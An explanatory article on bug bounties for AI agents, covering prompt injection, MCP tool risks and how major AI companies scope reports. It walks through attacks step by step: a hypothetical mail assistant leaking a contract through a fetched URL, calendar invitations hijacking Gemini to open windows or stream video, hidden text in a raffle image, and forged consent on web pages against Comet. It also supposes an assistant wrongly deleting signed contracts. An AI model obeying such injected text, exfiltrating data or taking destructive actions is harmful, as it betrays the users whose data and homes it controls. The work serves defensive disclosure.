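# Bug bounties for AI agents: prompt injection, tool-protocol abuse and data exfiltration as reportable vulnerabilities

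## How AI agents use tools and how bug bounties work

A bug bounty is a standing offer by a company or software project to pay outside researchers who find security flaws in its products and report them privately. These programmes developed around conventional software, where a flaw is usually a coding mistake, such as a missing permission check or a web form that passes a visitor's input straight to a database. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as mail, files, a browser or a code runner. It reads text from many sources, including strangers, and then acts, so an email containing malicious instructions can make it act against its user's interests even when the surrounding code runs as intended.

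Suppose an AI office assistant has tools to read its user's email, search the user's files and fetch web addresses. The user asks it to summarize new messages. One is from a stranger, and its text includes an instruction to find a certain contract in the files and send the contents to a web address the stranger controls. Whether the assistant follows that instruction depends on how the software around the model presents text to it.

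### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, and ordinary software does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes that software for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software combines general instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt. It converts the prompt into tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the model generates more tokens in reply. The reply is either a message to the user or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the values to pass to it. The software executes any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with a message, which may come after hundreds of tool calls. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes the same cycle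 as thought, action and observation.

The prompt grows with each step. In Codex, each new prompt within a turn begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a document added at the second step is still in the prompt at the fiftieth, unless the software condenses a long conversation to save space.

In a bad run, the mail assistant's software sends the model the request for a summary, and the model responds with a call to the mail tool. The tool returns twelve messages, including the stranger's, and the software appends them all to the prompt. Instead of writing the summary, the model then calls a tool to search the user's files for the contract. The call is well formed, so the software runs the search and appends the contract too. Next, the model calls a tool to fetch a web address that contains passages from the contract. Fetching an address sends it to the server at the other end, which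 the stranger runs, so those passages are now in the stranger's log file. The model then writes the summary of the morning's mail, which may be all the user ever sees.

All three tools worked as designed. The failure happened between two steps, when the agent called a tool because of a sentence in a message.

### Instructions and data in one stream

This is prompt injection: text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. Because the text came from an outsider and reached the user's agent through content the agent read, it is third-party prompt injection, which much of the literature calls indirect. (In a jailbreak, by contrast, the users themselves try to get a model past its content rules, and whether that belongs in a bug bounty at all is a question of scope.)

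Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack dating from the 1990s in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the programmer's command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database can never run the text as part of the command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models have no equivalent. He argues that a model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, with no built-in distinction between a command and text to summarise, so a complete cure may never come. Operating systems can also mark a region of memory so that the processor will not run anything stored there as code, but *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026)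 finds no widely adopted counterpart for language models.

Before a prompt reaches the model, a formatting step called the chat template joins its messages into one sequence and places special marker tokens around each message, along with a role such as system, user, assistant or tool. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out that outsiders cannot produce genuine markers in modern templates. If an email contains characters that look like a marker, the software turns them into ordinary text tokens. Developers also train models on an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and the user's outrank anything in a tool's output. The sequence therefore contains the information needed to recognise the email as tool output, and Edelman and colleagues argue that a network of only two layers could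 keep track of the roles.

Nothing forces the model to use the labels that distinguish user messages from tool results. The model learns how to treat these labels from examples, and in ordinary examples they are redundant because user messages sound like requests and tool results look like data. A model that goes by style will therefore do about as well in training as one that goes by the labels. The two behave differently only when someone writes a tool result that sounds like a user message.

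Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that shortcut inside working models. They wrapped identical passages in different role labels and trained simple classifiers to tell the labels apart from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran a short conversation about gardening through an open-weight OpenAI model. The labels made almost no difference to how the classifiers read the model's own reasoning, which they gave an average 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct labels, 83% with no labels and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as user text. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate also rose with role confusion, from 2% where the classifiers detected the least to 70% where they detected the most.

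Edelman and colleagues agree about the confusion but think style is only part of the explanation. In their tests, models also relied on structure, including crude imitations of the markers, and the relative influence of style and structure varied by model. In a small artificial training set-up, teaching a model to ignore injections that imitated a user's style made it more susceptible to injections that imitated the formatting. When they gave a 27-billion-parameter model similar training, the formatting attack still worked. They suggest this could be why leading models resist many familiar injections but still fail against these. This is plausible, but their experiments are much simpler than the training of a commercial model.

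Training helps models resist prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a training method from researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm. On a public set of simulated agent tasks, off-the-shelf injections succeeded against the retrained models in less than half a percent of attempts. Attackers that rewrote their injections around 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, which the researchers had picked for their known weakness. Since attackers can try repeatedly, this protection is much weaker than what a parameterised query gives a database. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly rates delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

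Tools increase the harm that prompt injection can do. At a security conference in June 2026, Ariel Fogel of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project said that a successful injection used to produce a bad answer but can now start a chain of real actions (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses two terms from older security work to describe what an attacker needs: a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For the mail assistant, the source is the inbox, since anyone can write to it, and the sink is the fetch tool.

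Removing either one stops this particular attack. David C relays a rule that would remove both, from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant that had just read a stranger's email would lose the file search and the fetch tool for the rest of the task. That would be safe, but it would also prevent much of what people want from such an assistant, like finding a document that a new client has requested by email.

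### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The MCP documentation calls the AI application the host and a program that offers it tools a server. The host connects to each server through a separate connector, called a client. The mail assistant might be a host with one server for mail and another for files. Each server supplies a list of its tools, with a name, a plain-language description and a schema of accepted inputs for each. The host gathers these entries and shows them to the model. When the model produces a tool call, the host routes it to the right server and adds the result to the conversation. The model's context therefore includes tool descriptions written by the server's author. The current specification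 dates from 28 July 2026. Its chapter on tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends but does not require that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. The protocol is widely used. When the maintainers released the new version, they counted close to half a billion downloads a month of their main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### The life of a bug report

A researcher who suspects that the mail assistant has this weakness should first read the programme's scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw for which it accepts or rewards reports. If the assistant is in scope, the researcher needs a proof of concept, a demonstration that somebody else can repeat. A careful one uses two of the researcher's own accounts. One holds an invented contract containing a unique string, and the other sends the email as the stranger would. The researcher asks the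 assistant for an ordinary summary, then checks the log of their own web server for the string. If it is there, the contract has left the account, and no real person's data was at risk. For most conventional flaws, one such demonstration is nearly enough proof, because the same input gives the same result every time. But a model's output usually involves some random sampling, so an email that worked for the researcher may fail when the programme's staff try it.

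They triage the report by checking it, rating it and routing it to whoever can act. The CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988, calls this stage validation and prioritisation in its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* and places it between reporting and remediation. Routing is harder for a flaw in an agent than for one in a web form. The developer of the model could train it to resist such emails better, the maker of the assistant could ask for the user's approval before every fetch, and the author of the fetch tool could limit the addresses it will contact. These may be three different companies, and each can argue that the other two are responsible for the fix.

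Many organisations rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard formula owned by the non-profit FIRST that gives a severity from 0 to 10. Under version 3, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels scores from 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, those from 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and anything above that as critical. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists the inputs to version 4, which include the privileges an attacker needs, how much a user has to do, and the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the vulnerable system and in others beyond it. In the mail assistant example, the stranger needs no privileges, and the loss of confidentiality is serious if the contract is sensitive. User interaction is harder to rate, because the user asked for a summary but never clicked on a link or approved anything. "Passive", the middle of the three settings,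 seems the best fit.

A programme pays only after it agrees that the flaw is genuine, as Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* explains, and the size of the reward commonly depends on severity. Someone then has to build and test a fix. For SQL injection, that can mean rewriting one query. For the mail assistant, better training would make a repeat less likely, while an approval step or a list of permitted addresses would limit the damage even when an injection succeeds. David C recommends relying mainly on safeguards like the approval step and the address list, which work the same way whatever the model produces.

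According to BSA, a trade association of software companies, programme terms typically require researchers to withhold details of a flaw until a fix has been developed, tested and released, so that attackers do not learn of it while it can still be exploited. The public record may then include a CVE, an identifier for one known vulnerability, made up of a year and a serial number. Researchers, vendors and customers' security teams can use it to be certain they mean the same flaw. A separate CVSS score rates the flaw's severity.

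How much that matters to users depends on where the software runs. The maker of an online assistant can fix it for everyone without users doing anything. But if the flaw is in an MCP server that people run on their own machines, each copy stays vulnerable until its owner hears of the problem and updates. For this reason, OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* advises public disclosure even when one of the project's own maintainers found the flaw and could have fixed it quietly.

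## Security flaw, safety issue or model behaviour: where programmes draw the line

A company that receives a report that the mail assistant leaked a contract could treat the leak as a security flaw, because private data reached someone with no right to it, or as a model behaviour problem, because no tool malfunctioned. The classification determines which team reads the report and whether the researcher is paid.

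### The first rules, in 2023

OpenAI opened its security bug bounty in April 2023, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*, and excluded most complaints about what its models wrote. In its rules on Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bounties for other companies, OpenAI explained that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Addressing them often takes substantial research, so the company directed such reports to a feedback form and paid nothing for them. The exclusions covered jailbreaks, hallucinations, malicious code that a model wrote on request, and running Python code that stayed inside the sealed-off sandbox OpenAI provides for that purpose.

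The one exception was that a content issue could earn a reward if it also had a directly verifiable security impact on a service in scope. This matters much more for a chatbot that can open files and fetch web addresses than for one that can only produce text. OpenAI still had this wording in its rules in November 2025.

The revision history of Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* begins on 12 October 2023. Two weeks later, Google (2023) published criteria for bugs in its own AI products, following voluntary commitments that it and other companies had made at the White House that July. Google accepted prompt injections that victims cannot see and that change the state of their accounts or assets. It also accepted injections into tools whose responses are used to make decisions that directly affect victims. It excluded cases where users got a model to produce offensive or false text in their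 own session. It accepted backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, only if the model's output was used to change a victim's account or data.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when used in an unexpected way. A security vulnerability is a loophole that needs a fix, whereas an abuse risk often comes with the feature itself, so Google would usually keep the feature and add protections against exploitation at scale. In Google Maps, for example, a technique for posting masses of fake reviews without detection qualifies, but a report that one particular business has fake ratings does not.

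### Security, safety and content

The companies now sort reports into security, safety and content, though they disagree about what belongs where. A security flaw lets an attacker do something that the system's permissions should prevent, such as reading another person's files. A content issue is a fault in the output itself, such as a slur, an invented fact or instructions for making a weapon. "Safety" is the loosest of the three terms. OpenAI (2026) uses it for serious risks of abuse and harm, even if they do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability.

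The *Program Scope* of 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for generative AI, separates security flaws from content issues mainly by whether an attacker can use the application to read, write or execute things without authorisation. If the attack changes only the model's output, 0DIN calls it a jailbreak and files it under models instead of applications, but it pays for both.

The mail assistant has a security flaw by this test, and Google and Microsoft would agree. But OpenAI lists the same kind of attack in its safety programme, so a programme's name doesn't reliably show what it accepts.

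The labels also affect the public record. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE identifiers to technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data, but jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses are ineligible.

### Google and Microsoft: scope by outcome

In October 2025 Google moved AI reports from its abuse programme to a new AI Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP), as Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* describes. The new programme accepts eight kinds of outcome, which Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* and Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* set out. Outcome codes start with S for security or A for abuse.

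- S1, rogue actions: an attack changes a victim's account or data, with a clear security impact.
- S2, sensitive data exfiltration: an attack leaks a victim's sensitive information without the victim's approval.
- A1, phishing enablement: an attacker plants lasting web code that other people see on a Google-branded site, without a warning that a user wrote it. The result has to be a convincing lure.
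- A2, model theft: an attacker extracts a model's parameters, the numbers that training produced.
- A3, context manipulation: an attacker makes a lasting change to a victim's AI environment.
- A4, access control bypass: an attacker gets data out of resources that should be inaccessible.
- A5, unauthorised product usage: somebody turns on features on Google's servers without authorisation.
- A6, cross-user denial of service: an attacker persistently stops a product from working for someone else.

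Context manipulation must also happen without significant user interaction, according to Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs*. An email that plants a false instruction in an assistant's long-term memory might qualify, even if the assistant never acts on it.

Prompt injection is not on the list because the list covers outcomes, and prompt injection is a method. Google accepts indirect injection that causes one of the eight outcomes. It excludes jailbreaks and direct prompt injection, in which users manipulate the model in their own session. Google's own examples, relayed in Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that summarises all of somebody's email and sends the summary to the attacker's account. The second is very close to what happened with the mail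 assistant. The omission of prompt injection from the list is often misread. SecurityWeek reported that prompt injections were out of scope, and a researcher who took that to mean all of them could discard a valid S2 report.

Google wants complaints about content to go through the feedback functions in its products. Such reports should include the model used, the context and other metadata.

Microsoft also rates an attack by its effect on the victim. Its severity classification for AI systems lists a prompt injection as Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no interaction from the user. If the user has to click something, the rating drops to Important. Microsoft gives the same ratings to input perturbation, a very different technique in which an attacker makes small changes to a valid input so that the model gets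 it wrong.

Microsoft's Copilot bounty excludes injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker. It also excludes content issues and cases where the model only appears to run code. Researchers can still send content issues to Microsoft's security team by marking them as "AI derived harm". The team decides whether to investigate based partly on how detailed the model's response was and whether the information was already available, but it does not assign a severity.

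Some of Microsoft's other exclusions concern who is responsible for the flaw. Researchers should report vulnerabilities in an OpenAI model to OpenAI, even if they found them through Copilot. Microsoft also excluded flaws in agents that users had designed insecurely from a Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty, which ran from February to March 2026 for participants in a live hacking event. If a customer had built the mail assistant and given it an unrestricted fetch tool, Microsoft could have rejected the report under that exclusion, however much data leaked.

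Programmes disagree even about what counts as an outcome. Under its 2023 criteria, Google accepted reports of system prompt extraction (obtaining the standing instructions that an operator gives a model) if the prompt contained sensitive information. Microsoft does not consider this a vulnerability, and Anthropic publishes its own system prompts.

### OpenAI and Anthropic: separate programmes

OpenAI added a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026. Its agent category, which includes MCP risks, covers third-party prompt injection that, at least half the time, makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the products in scope include agents, connectors and MCP integrations. The category also covers agents that perform disallowed actions on OpenAI's website at scale, and other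 potentially harmful actions if the report shows plausible and material harm.

The rest of the programme has less to do with agents. It covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including model output that reveals information related to reasoning, and ways around account controls, such as evading a ban or bypassing anti-bot measures. If a flaw gives users access to data or functions beyond their permissions, OpenAI wants it reported to its Security programme instead.

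The mail assistant could fit either description, since an outsider hijacked the agent with text and then obtained data without permission. OpenAI names this kind of attack in the Safety programme, so a researcher should start there. The two teams share triage and can move reports between programmes, so a wrong guess matters less, but the rewards differ. The journalist Tom Quinn gives a maximum of $7,500 for agent flaws in the Safety programme, whereas exceptional findings in the Security programme can earn a base reward of $100,000, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

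Jailbreaks are out of scope in the Safety programme too. OpenAI's examples are jailbreaks that make a model use rude language or return information easily found with a search engine. It will consider other flaws case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". In 2023 OpenAI excluded safety issues on the ground that they had no discrete fix. By 2026 it treated a discrete fix as a condition that some safety issues could meet.

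Anthropic runs its public bug bounty on the HackerOne platform. The policy dated 7 May 2026 covers only vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code, and excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. It does not mention prompt injection. Presumably an injection that only makes the model write something strange is out of scope, while one that gets past a permission check counts as a flaw in code.

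According to Anthropic's notes on its coding agent, Claude Code, the company accepts reports of ways to execute commands without going through the agent's permission prompt. It does not accept reports about a mode in which the user lets Claude Code edit files without asking. Other software may run the edited files, but Anthropic considers that the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on. So Anthropic's line depends on whether the agent bypassed a permission check or used a permission it already had.

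In the disclosure policy that this bounty replaced, Anthropic (2026) excluded all red-teaming and adversarial testing of its models. That exclusion could have ruled out a prompt injection report, whatever damage the injection did. The new policy leaves out that wording. A report on the mail assistant's leak is therefore in a better position, although it would still be sensible to describe the failed permission check first and the model's susceptibility to injection second.

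Both companies do pay for some jailbreaks, in separate programmes. In August 2024 Anthropic began inviting selected researchers to attack an unreleased safety system. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that Anthropic accepted only repeatable flaws that could consistently produce a variety of bad outputs. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) is open to applications and pays for universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across a wide range of prompts, if they reveal detailed information about biological threats. Anthropic has since added a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities in its Claude Fable 5 model. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for universal jailbreaks in biology into an ongoing private programme.

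The last column of the table shows how each programme would probably treat an email from a stranger that makes an agent leak a private file.

| Programme and date of rules | Accepts | Excludes | The leaked file |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security, November 2025 | Conventional flaws; content issues with a directly verifiable security impact | Jailbreaks, hallucinations, code that runs inside the sandbox | Possibly in scope, but OpenAI may move it to Safety |
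| OpenAI Safety, March 2026 | Third-party prompt injection, other harmful agent actions, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks, general content-policy bypasses | In scope by name |
| Google AI VRP, October 2025 | Outcomes S1–S2 and A1–A6 | Direct prompt injection, jailbreaks, other content issues | In scope as S2 |
| Microsoft Copilot, April 2026 | Flaws of at least Moderate severity with a direct impact on customers' security | Injection that affects only the attacker, system prompt leaks, content issues | In scope as Critical or Important |
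| Anthropic Bug Bounty, May 2026 | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | Unclear; stronger if a permission check failed |
| Anthropic Model Safety, March 2026 | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats, from accepted applicants | Technical flaws, narrow jailbreaks | Out of scope |

### The argument for leaving content out

The companies' reasons and conditions add up to an argument against paying for content issues in an ordinary bug bounty:

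1. A bounty needs a discrete flaw, which the programme can tell apart from other flaws and mark as fixed.
2. It needs a victim other than the person who found the flaw.
3. It needs a fix that the company can actually make.
4. Content issues lack at least one of these, so they belong somewhere else.

Programmes need a discrete flaw because of how bounties pay. Anthropic rewards only the first reproducible report of a flaw, and pays once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. These rules are hard to apply to jailbreaks. If every rewording counts as a new flaw, one weakness in a model can produce any number of payments, but if all rewordings count as the same flaw, nobody after the first reporter has a reason to look.

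These programmes require a victim because of what they are supposed to protect. Microsoft's bounty is for flaws with a direct and demonstrable impact on its customers' security, and people who trick a model in their own session have not attacked anyone else. OpenAI's Security programme promises credit to the first person who reports a unique vulnerability that leads to "a code or configuration change", and months of research into better training would not be much like that kind of fix.

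The mail assistant case clearly has a victim. The model's tendency to obey instructions in emails is not a discrete flaw, because a reworded email may work after the original has stopped working, and David C doubts that this tendency can be completely cured. But the path from the inbox to the fetch tool is specific, and the maker can close it with an approval step or an address list. The report therefore passes if the programme assesses the application, but has trouble meeting the tests for a discrete flaw and a fix if the programme assesses only the model.

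In the first year of its AI bug bounty, Google received over 140 reports about generative AI, and about one in six led a product team to add a mitigation, according to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. That was similar to the rate across Google's bounties as a whole. The comparison is encouraging for prompt injection, but it doesn't apply to jailbreaks, which Google had already excluded.

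Programmes may also decline to pay for a flaw as a separate finding when they are working on a broader fix. Anthropic is developing a general fix for bypasses of Claude Code's permission prompt, and expects to close many new reports as duplicates if that fix will cover them. Microsoft likewise may not pay for vulnerability patterns for which it is investigating broad mitigations. This is reasonable from an engineering point of view, but hard on a researcher who has a working attack with a real victim and may have no way to know that a fix is under way.

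An ordinary jailbreak, such as a user talking a chatbot into giving detailed help with a biological weapon, is not a very discrete flaw, so the private programmes set the test in advance. Anthropic gives accepted participants a set of harmful biological questions and grades how detailed and accurate the answers are. OpenAI uses a predefined biosafety challenge. These programmes reward a general technique over a single bad answer, just as Google rewards a way to flood Maps with fake reviews over a report of one business's ratings.

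The victim of a jailbreak is harder to identify. The user wanted the answer, and nobody else's account was harmed. The people at risk are members of the public who may never have used the product. Google's and Microsoft's prompt injection rules do not cover them, because those rules apply only to harm to another user. That limit is sensible for a team whose job is protecting accounts, but a jailbreak that really helped somebody make a weapon could do far more harm than a leaked contract.

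Some programmes consider whether a model gave an attacker help that wasn't already available. OpenAI excludes information that is easy to find with a search engine, and in 2023 Google excluded harmful uses that were already possible with other tools. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks gives the lowest rating to a jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do.

At least some jailbreaks can also be fixed. Anthropic's biology programme targets its classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses of the main model. A universal jailbreak in that programme is a way past a particular safeguard, which Anthropic can work on without solving the whole problem of model behaviour. This looks much more like conventional security than the arguments of 2023 would suggest.

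Anthropic's draft severity scale also shows a weakness in bounties that require a fix. Anthropic may rate a jailbreak as *more* severe if it has no near-term mitigation, while under such a bounty the lack of a fix is a reason to reject the report. The two rules serve different purposes, since the scale measures danger and the bounty rule decides what to pay for. But a company that relied on such a bounty alone would give researchers the least encouragement to report the problems it was least prepared for. Free reporting channels and the private programmes help with this.

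The argument is therefore a good reason to keep ordinary jailbreaks out of a public bug bounty, but not a good reason never to pay for them.

**Harm without an attacker.** Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to clear out old newsletters, and it deletes a folder of signed contracts. The victim is obvious. If the deletion tool never asks for confirmation, the flaw is fairly discrete and easy to fix. If the model misjudges one task in a thousand, the flaw and the fix are both harder to identify. Even so, this case meets the three conditions about as well as the leaked contract does, and better than most jailbreaks.

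A report of harm that no attacker caused would still be hard to get accepted in nearly all of these programmes. Google defines its main categories by what an attack does to a victim, and Microsoft's ratings for prompt injection depend on what an attacker gains. OpenAI's Safety programme comes closest to accepting such a report, since its announcement includes other potentially harmful actions by agents and does not say that an attacker must cause them. But the detailed rules quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* require a design or implementation issue that an attacker could abuse and that has a clear mitigation, and they exclude "general product improvements".

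So the argument has an unstated condition that there must be an attacker. The best reason for this condition is that attackers seek out rare failures and repeat them. A failure that happens by accident once in a thousand tasks will keep happening at about that rate, unless an attacker learns to trigger it whenever doing so is profitable. A practical reason is that, without the condition, a bounty programme could end up paying for reports of every mistake an agent makes.

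The condition leaves out useful evidence, because the same missing confirmation step may allow both an accident and an attack. A researcher who sees the assistant delete the wrong folder could use two test accounts to check whether an email from one can make the assistant delete files in the other, which would be a reportable flaw.

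## Third-party prompt injection: whose text, whose agent, whose harm

Having an attacker is not enough to make a report acceptable. OpenAI's Safety programme also requires a victim and some harm. Other companies word their rules differently, but a prompt injection that they would accept generally meets four conditions:

1. An attacker controls some text.
2. Another person's agent reads it.
3. The agent does something that person did not ask for.
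4. Harm follows.

Requiring an attacker's text rules out accidents, such as the mail assistant deleting the wrong folder. Requiring another person's agent rules out self-injection, in which people type a malicious prompt into their own session. A user who gets the mail assistant to send their own contract to their own server has obtained nothing new. A video of this can look just like a real attack, with the same tool calls and the same result, but there is no route by which a stranger's text could get in. A researcher who finds a phrase that works in the chat box therefore has to try it again in an email or a shared document, where it may fail because of the instruction hierarchy.

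Users can also attack somebody else from their own session. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) distinguishes attacks by the user from attacks on the user. Its examples of attacks by the user include making a company's chatbot grant discounts and extracting data from the database behind it. Such attacks are not third-party prompt injection, but they can still reveal a security flaw if the chatbot can reach data that the customer can't. The report should then focus on the missing access control, because the exact prompt hardly matters.

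If a report must show that the assistant took an action the user did not ask for, an accurate summary of a false email does not qualify. Suppose a stranger's email falsely says that a meeting has moved to Thursday, and the assistant repeats this in its summary. The user may miss the meeting, but they asked for a summary and got one, and the same lie would have misled someone who read the email themselves.

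The harm condition excludes an email that makes the assistant end its summary with a joke, because this proves only that the model follows instructions in emails, which companies already know. It is less clear whether the condition excludes a scenario that Nassi and colleagues tested, in which a calendar invitation made Google Assistant read out abuse and a false medical diagnosis to its user. They rated this a high risk because it was easy to do and could distress the victim, but a programme that excludes content issues, as Google's now does, might well reject it.

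### The calendar attacks on Gemini

Most of the attacks in *Invitation Is All You Need!* affected more than Gemini's replies. In one, the attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. The victim later asks Gemini about upcoming events. A central model, the orchestrator, passes the question to a calendar agent, which returns a list of event titles that includes the attacker's.

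Google had tried to contain this kind of problem by letting only the orchestrator start other agents and by keeping each agent's working context private. But the calendar agent had to send its output, which included the malicious title, to the orchestrator. The attacker's instructions therefore reached the one component that could call all the others.

The title contained an instruction for Gemini to wait until the user typed something like "thanks" and then open a window through Google Home, which controls household devices. When the victim thanked Gemini for reading out the events, the title was still in the orchestrator's context, and the window opened.

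Similar titles made Gemini turn on a boiler, delete a calendar event and start a Zoom call that streamed video from the victim's phone. Another pair made it send the titles of six meetings to an outside server. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which breaks the Zoom attack into stages, classifies the step from reading a calendar to opening links as social engineering. In that attack, the title gave Gemini a new role as an agent whose job was to open links.

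Nassi and colleagues list 14 scenarios and rate ten of them as high risk or worse. The evidence is weaker for some scenarios than for others. For disinformation planted in long-term memory, they rely on an earlier demonstration by others, and they infer from their success in stealing email that a self-spreading worm is possible. They ran every test on their own accounts. A victim's calendar settings can block invitations from unknown senders, but the researchers expect most people to keep the default. They add that the attacker may be someone the victim knows, such as a boss, a spouse or a former friend.

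The window attack meets all four conditions. The attacker wrote the title, the victim's assistant read it, the victim asked only for a list of events, and an open window could let in a burglar.

The researchers reported their findings through Google's bug bounty on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy fixes, and met the researchers in March. By late June it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers that look for injected instructions. Google's statement thanked the researchers but called their techniques "theoretical", even though they had filmed the attacks working on Google's products.

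### How much the victim can do

The victim of the window attack asked a question and said thank you. Some people would call this a one-click attack because the victim has to do something, while others would call it zero-click because people check their calendars all the time anyway. Nassi and colleagues call it "1/2-click".

Their scoring system shows why this matters. They estimate an attack's likelihood by averaging six factors, each scored from 0 to 3. User interaction gets 3 if the victim does nothing, 2 for a routine action, 1 for an unusual one, and 0 if the victim has to do a lot, such as typing in personal details. The other five factors cover equipment, expertise, timing, knowledge of the target and preparation. By the researchers' description, the calendar attacks score 3, 2, 3, 2 and 3 on those, plus 2 for interaction, which gives:

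(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

An average of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". If the attack needed no interaction, the average would rise to about 2.7 and the label would stay the same. If it needed an unusual action, the average would fall to about 2.3 and the label would drop to "likely". So the important boundary is between routine and unusual actions, which makes sense for an assistant that reads nothing until somebody asks it to. Microsoft's severity ratings instead distinguish between no interaction and a click, so it is less clear how an ordinary question would count.

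**The victim pastes the text.** Suppose a website offers a meal-planning prompt with an extra instruction hidden in it, and a visitor copies the whole thing into an assistant. The software labels the text as the user's own message, but this is third-party injection because the attacker wrote it, regardless of who entered it. Programmes exclude self-injection because the attacker and the victim are the same person, which is not the case here.

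It also matters whether the victim could see the instruction. If someone pastes a plainly visible request to forward their email, they have asked the agent to do it, and a programme could reasonably treat the attack as an ordinary scam. That reasoning doesn't apply to hidden text, because the victim didn't know the instruction was there. Even then, having to copy and paste the text makes the attack less likely to succeed, and some rules exclude attacks that need significant user interaction.

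**The victim approves a misleading confirmation.** *Meta AI Indirect Prompt Injection*, by the pseudonymous researcher ElVec10 (2026), describes an attack that uses a picture of a raffle ticket. Faint text below the visible design contains a request for help finding a raffle confirmation in the user's inbox. The victim uploads the picture and types a short command, as the ticket instructs. Meta AI treats the faint text as the user's request and displays a genuine permission screen for Gmail or Outlook. The victim grants access, thinking this is how to claim the prize.

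Nothing on the permission screen is false, but the attacker invented the reason for it to appear. It would be hard to argue that the victim wanted this, or that they did not agree to it. The harm is also incomplete at that point, because the permission goes to Meta AI and the attacker would need a further step to get anything out of the inbox.

A confirmation that omits the important detail is a simpler case. If the mail assistant asks whether to open a link, and the link's address contains passages from a contract, the user has agreed to open a link but hasn't agreed to send the contract. The injection meets the third condition despite the approval, and the company can fix the confirmation screen. If the screen shows the file and the recipient and the user still approves, the report is much weaker. Because Google responded to the calendar attacks partly by adding confirmations, future reports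 may often depend on what a confirmation displayed.

An attacker can also forge consent without involving the user. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes tests of Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. One web page contained a fake user request, with a line marking its end, that authorised the agent to share personal information with a particular site. A second page relied on that authorisation to make the agent open Gmail, collect the contents of the emails and send them to an attacker's address. The user had authorised none of this, so the test for the third condition must be what the user actually did, even if the model's context contains what looks like permission. Perplexity, which worked with Trail of Bits on the audit, closed the gaps before launch.

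### Hostile repositories

Hostile code repositories also raise the question of consent. Software projects are full of instructions that are meant to be run, such as build scripts and set-up commands. If someone tells an agent to install and run a stranger's program and it turns out to be malware, the agent has still done what they asked.

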